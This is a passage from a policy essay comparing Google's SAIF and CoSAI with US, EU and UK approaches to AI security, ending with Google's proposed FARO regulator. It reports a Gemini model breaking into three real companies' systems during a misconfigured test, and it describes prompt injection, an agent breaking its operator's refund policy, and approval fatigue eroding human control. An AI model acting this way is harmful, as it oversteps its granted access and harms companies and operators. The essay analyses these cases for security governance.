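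In October 2026, NIST joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)). They recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, monitoring it for unexpected activity, and building a way to shut it down quickly. Google's principles would lead to much the same measures, but the agencies say they built on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to handling security incidents.

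The agencies are also mainly concerned with a different danger, an agent that breaks its operator's rules without anyone telling it to. The refund assistant would be an example if it started sending refunds to unhappy customers on its own, against the retailer's policy. If a hidden instruction in an email made it pay a thief, the agencies would not treat that as the agent's own failure, because it was following an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection of this kind falls under another NIST project, a catalogue of attacks on AI. NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against agents on 9 November and will accept comments until 18 December, so Google and CoSAI still have time to respond.

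### What Hansen told Congress

Royal Hansen, Google's vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering, testified on 17 December 2025 before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security. In his written statement, he presented SAIF as both the framework that governs how Google builds security into its own AI and the company's answer to an industry-wide need for standards. He said SAIF 2.0 extends the framework to agents, and described CoSAI as a way to "help advance the framework".

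Most of Hansen's account of the six elements repeats the 2023 launch post almost word for word, including the SQL injection comparison that David C called dangerous that same month. Elsewhere in the statement, Hansen was more careful, telling the subcommittees that protection against indirect prompt injection needs several layers and remains "an ongoing process". He also added that the vast majority of successful attacks, with or without AI, target old systems, which supports Snyder's emphasis on ordinary weaknesses.

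Hansen said CoSAI had made "significant strides" and listed its four workstreams as the areas of progress. He did not say how many companies use its guidance or give an example of an attack it had stopped.

Hansen's statement does not repeat Google's 2024 request that governments write secure AI principles into their rules. It also does not mention NIST, which had opened its draft Profile for public comment the day before.

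## Do outsiders think industry should set AI security standards?

Few outsiders object to companies helping to write AI security standards. Critics usually complain that nobody checks whether companies follow the standards. Most of them write about voluntary AI standards in general. Only a handful of published assessments cover SAIF itself, and they tend to give it a paragraph or a table column alongside several other frameworks.

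### Nobody has to comply

Elad Schulman, chief executive of the AI security company Lasso Security, names both SAIF and CoSAI in SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*. He complains of "too much fragmentation, and too little enforceability", and wants controls that an auditor can check, backed by independent certification. Companies that had to pass such an audit might well buy products like his, but the complaint is accurate, because SAIF has no auditor and no penalty.

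Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, call private companies' handling of AI risk "sporadic and selective at best" and warn that a framework can lend legitimacy to harmful practices. They were writing about social harms, not security, but a security framework with no pass mark carries a similar danger. For high-risk AI, *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a regulator that would examine technical evidence along with a company's safety culture and security practices.

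However, an industry can enforce a standard without government backing. Schulman mentions PCI DSS, the security standard for handling payment cards. The card companies wrote it, and banks enforce it through their contracts with shops. A shop that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. The retailer with the refund assistant almost certainly has to follow it already.

So weak enforcement is a fault of SAIF rather than of every industry-led standard. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could demand AI security measures from their suppliers in the same way. But a contract needs terms that somebody can check, and SAIF's six elements are too general for that.

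### Companies write the rules for themselves

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, describe SAIF briefly and then assess the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google as a group. They say that running AI systems at scale gives these companies practical knowledge that academic research alone cannot supply. But they also say that companies often tailor guidelines to their own products and keep much of their method secret, so outsiders can't verify it. Cisco is not a neutral judge, since it helped to found CoSAI, and the report's comparison table gives Cisco's own framework a "Yes" in all seven categories and the industry guidelines a "Yes" in none.

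Industry also moves faster than government. Google published its principles for AI agents in May 2025, whereas NIST's Cyber AI Profile was still a draft in November 2026. Voluntary guidance can outlast the laws and executive orders that support it, as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has. Colorado's AI Act gave companies a legal defence if they followed the framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). President Trump had already rescinded the 2023 executive order that promoted the framework.

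These are good reasons for companies to draft the rules, but weaker ones for letting them decide how strict the rules should be. A cloud provider knows better than anyone how its default settings can fail, but it also has to pay to change them.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) suggests that NIST's AI framework is so general that developers of the most advanced models may struggle to find their gaps, and that a detailed list of controls would help. The paper says NIST would ideally lead that work, but an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, could potentially do it.

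### Too many frameworks for a small company

Schulman says that existing frameworks differ even in how they define AI. Chang and colleagues say that without a common set of categories, it is hard to compare companies' security. Schulman proposes a new universal standard and Cisco offers its own framework, so each would add to the number of frameworks.

Some of the overlap is harmless. If the retailer limits its assistant to looking up orders and requesting refunds, that one change helps it follow SAIF, CoSAI's principles and the practices that US agencies published in October 2026. The expense comes from proving the same thing to each customer in a different format. CoSAI can reduce that expense only if its members retire their own frameworks.

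Small organisations have a harder time following AI guidance. NIST's companion guide for generative AI contains more than 200 suggested actions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which compares frameworks for AI agents, lists the audience for Google's guidance as chief security officers, security architects and enterprise builders, roles that a shop with 20 employees does not have.

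It may not need them if its suppliers do most of the security work, as a rented model's owner does in protecting the weights. Shared help would also be cheap. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who rated a free collection of trusted tools and guidance among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security.

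But relying on suppliers works only if their default settings are safe, since a small customer may never change them.

### Public keys that became secret

For years Google told developers that they could safely put certain API keys in the public code of a website. A Google Maps key, for example, only identified whose account the map belonged to. Willison (2026) explains that if somebody later switched on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, the old Maps key also began to work for Gemini, and Google did not warn the developer. Anyone who copied the key from the website could then reach files uploaded to Gemini and use the model at the developer's expense.

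In February 2026 the security company Truffle Security reported finding nearly 3,000 such keys on public websites. Several belonged to Google itself, and one of those had been online since February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Truffle also found that new keys were "Unrestricted" by default, so each worked with every service enabled in the project, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google fixed the central flaw some months later. In the meantime, developers told Truffle about unexpectedly large bills.

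Google said SAIF was meant to make AI secure by default, but here its own default was unsafe. The case shows that a company can write a framework, use it internally and still ship a product that contradicts it. Small customers can't simply trust their suppliers, because a developer who followed Google's instructions exactly could still end up exposed.

The case is weaker evidence that a law would have worked better. No legislator would have thought to write a rule about Maps keys. A more general rule, that a key gains no new powers unless its owner grants them, would have caught the flaw. A company, an industry group or a government could have written that rule, and a tester could check it in an afternoon. By contrast, before anyone can test whether a product is "secure by default", someone has to specify what the phrase requires.

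Truffle counted exposed keys, not thefts, so its figure does not show how many developers lost money. Outside researchers found the problem without a system of audits. Publicity can push a company that follows only voluntary rules to fix its problems, though in this case the fix took months.

### Gemini in the wrong networks

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies while Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, was testing its hacking skills. Irregular had apparently misconfigured the test, which let the model reach the open internet (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system, and used login details from a public repository to enter the other two.

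Heather Adkins, the Google executive who introduced CoSAI in 2024, said Gemini had mistaken the three websites for part of the test and stopped each time it detected it had reached a real company, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Gemini reportedly took no information.

Under Google's own principles, an agent's powers must have limits, and an effective limit on network access would have prevented all three break-ins. The advice was sound, but SAIF does not oblige Google or its contractors to follow it. A legal duty might not have prevented the mistake either, since Irregular presumably meant to keep the model inside the test.

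The incident also complicates the case for independent checks. Irregular is the kind of outside specialist that critics of self-assessment want, and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents linked to its tests. Testers need standards too, because when a few specialists test most of the leading models, one faulty set-up can affect several companies at once.

Irregular's own staff have argued for such standards, including Gekker, the lead author of *AI Security Priorities*. The experts in that study placed protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important priorities. They placed technical security standards among the ten most cost-effective, but not the ten most important. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit if others adopt their recommendations. RAND, which co-wrote the paper, had independent reviewers look for bias.

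A legal duty would have made the clearest difference to disclosure. Irregular says it notified the affected AI companies in late July. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic published its own account on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Google made sure the three companies knew, but the public learned of the break-ins from the Wall Street Journal on 18 September. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the matter quiet "for months". That is true counting from the break-ins in May, but if Google learned of them from Irregular's notice, it had known for about seven weeks. Either way, each company chose when to disclose, and a legal reporting deadline would have removed that choice.

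### Do the frameworks cover the threats?

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, rated 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. To compile the threats, they used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidates from a long technical description of such systems, and a certified specialist reviewed the results. An OWASP framework scored highest, at 65.3%. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework scored 48.7%, and an entry labelled "Google SecAI", presumably SAIF or Google's guidance on agents, scored 44.0%.

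Those figures probably overstate how well every framework does. They look like average marks out of three, and if the lowest possible mark is one, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still score 33%. If the scale started at zero instead, OWASP would get about 48%, NIST 23% and Google 16%. Those lower scores would fit the paper's other finding that no framework covers most of the threats in any category.

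The list gives every threat equal weight, including obscure ways to inflate a cloud bill, so a low score is not damning. But some of the threats, such as approval fatigue, expose real weaknesses in Google's advice. If five agents each ask a person to approve one step of a refund, the person may soon approve everything without reading it, and the human control that Google recommends would then give the retailer little protection.

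Government frameworks also have gaps. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines three of them line by line: NIST's AI framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's privacy regulator, and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. It does not cover SAIF. Its five researchers recorded 136 passages that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written, and four industry experts reviewed a sample. Many were vague. The UK toolkit, for instance, calls for "appropriate" technical measures against bias without naming any.

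According to the study's abstract, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, and the UK toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. By the study's own formula, though, these percentages are the share of recorded concerns that the researchers rated as high risk or worse. They do not measure how many of the threats to AI a framework misses. The counts in the study's results table also give different percentages, between 61% and 63% for all three frameworks, so the frameworks barely differ on this measure. The study's useful finding is that the frameworks are vague, and that the government ones are evidently no less vague than Google's.

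### What the EU and the UK do instead

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to protect them against attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also secure the model and the infrastructure it runs on. Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce this duty from August 2026.

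The refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act's cybersecurity rules for such systems would not apply, even if a thief used the assistant to empty the refund account. The retailer would still have to tell customers that they were dealing with a machine.

The Act says little about how to secure even the systems it covers. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises the Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 for telling organisations to assess risks without prescribing a method. The EU leaves that detail to European standards bodies, whose committees include experts from companies. Most providers of high-risk systems may also assess their own compliance. The EU's system therefore differs from SAIF more in who can punish a company for ignoring the details than in who writes them. The European standards ran late,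 and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, due to start in August 2026, by up to 16 months. That delay supports Google's argument about speed.

The UK chose a voluntary approach but put the government in charge of the text. In January 2025 the government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to the disposal of old models and data. ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies and governments, turned the code into a technical specification that April. ETSI has since upgraded the specification to a full European standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026.

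No law requires the retailer to follow the ETSI standard, but the retailer could copy the provisions it cares about into its contract with the AI supplier, since they are numbered and many use the word "shall". SAIF's six elements include no comparable provisions. For a small company that can't audit its supplier, this may be the most useful difference between the two.

The British example also weakens the claim that only industry can move quickly. The government's code became an ETSI specification in about three months. CoSAI launched six months before the code came out and was still working on its scorecard in 2026.

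### Google's proposed regulator

In June 2026 Google itself proposed more oversight than SAIF provides, at least for the most advanced models. Its white paper suggests a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), which companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Google's Kent Walker, not Snyder, presented the proposal on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Walker (2026) writes that the body could set safety standards and "verify independent, voluntary audits". Widely used AI applications, which would include the refund assistant, would stay under existing laws, adapted where necessary.

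Google compares the idea to several American bodies, including the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid. Both have powers that Walker's summary does not mention. Brokers who deal with the public must generally join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. Power companies must follow the grid standards or face penalties. The American Medical Association, also on Google's list, is a poor model because doctors don't have to join it and state medical boards issue their licences.

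A Lawfare contributor proposed the idea before Google did, calling in April for a body modelled on FINRA, and writes that Google adopted the structure under a new name. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a similar body and told Axios he wanted it working before the end of the year. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

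Some outsiders reacted favorably, including David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and usually an opponent of technology regulation. He said that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to Fortune (2026). Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Duffy published advice at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, on how to design the regulator well. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

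A more critical analysis in Tech Policy Press objects to Google's distinction between frontier models, which would get a special regulator, and everyday AI, which would mostly stay under familiar law. It argues that by drawing this line, Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". The 2026 cases give this objection some support. A frontier regulator might well have taken an interest in Gemini's break-ins, but the exposed API keys, which left developers with the bills, were an ordinary flaw in a cloud product.

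FARO's board would include independent members as well as industry representatives, which partly addresses the complaint that companies write rules for themselves. How well FARO addresses the complaint about enforcement depends on the audits. An AI company could presumably decline a voluntary audit and keep selling its models, whereas a stockbroker cannot refuse a FINRA examination and stay in business.
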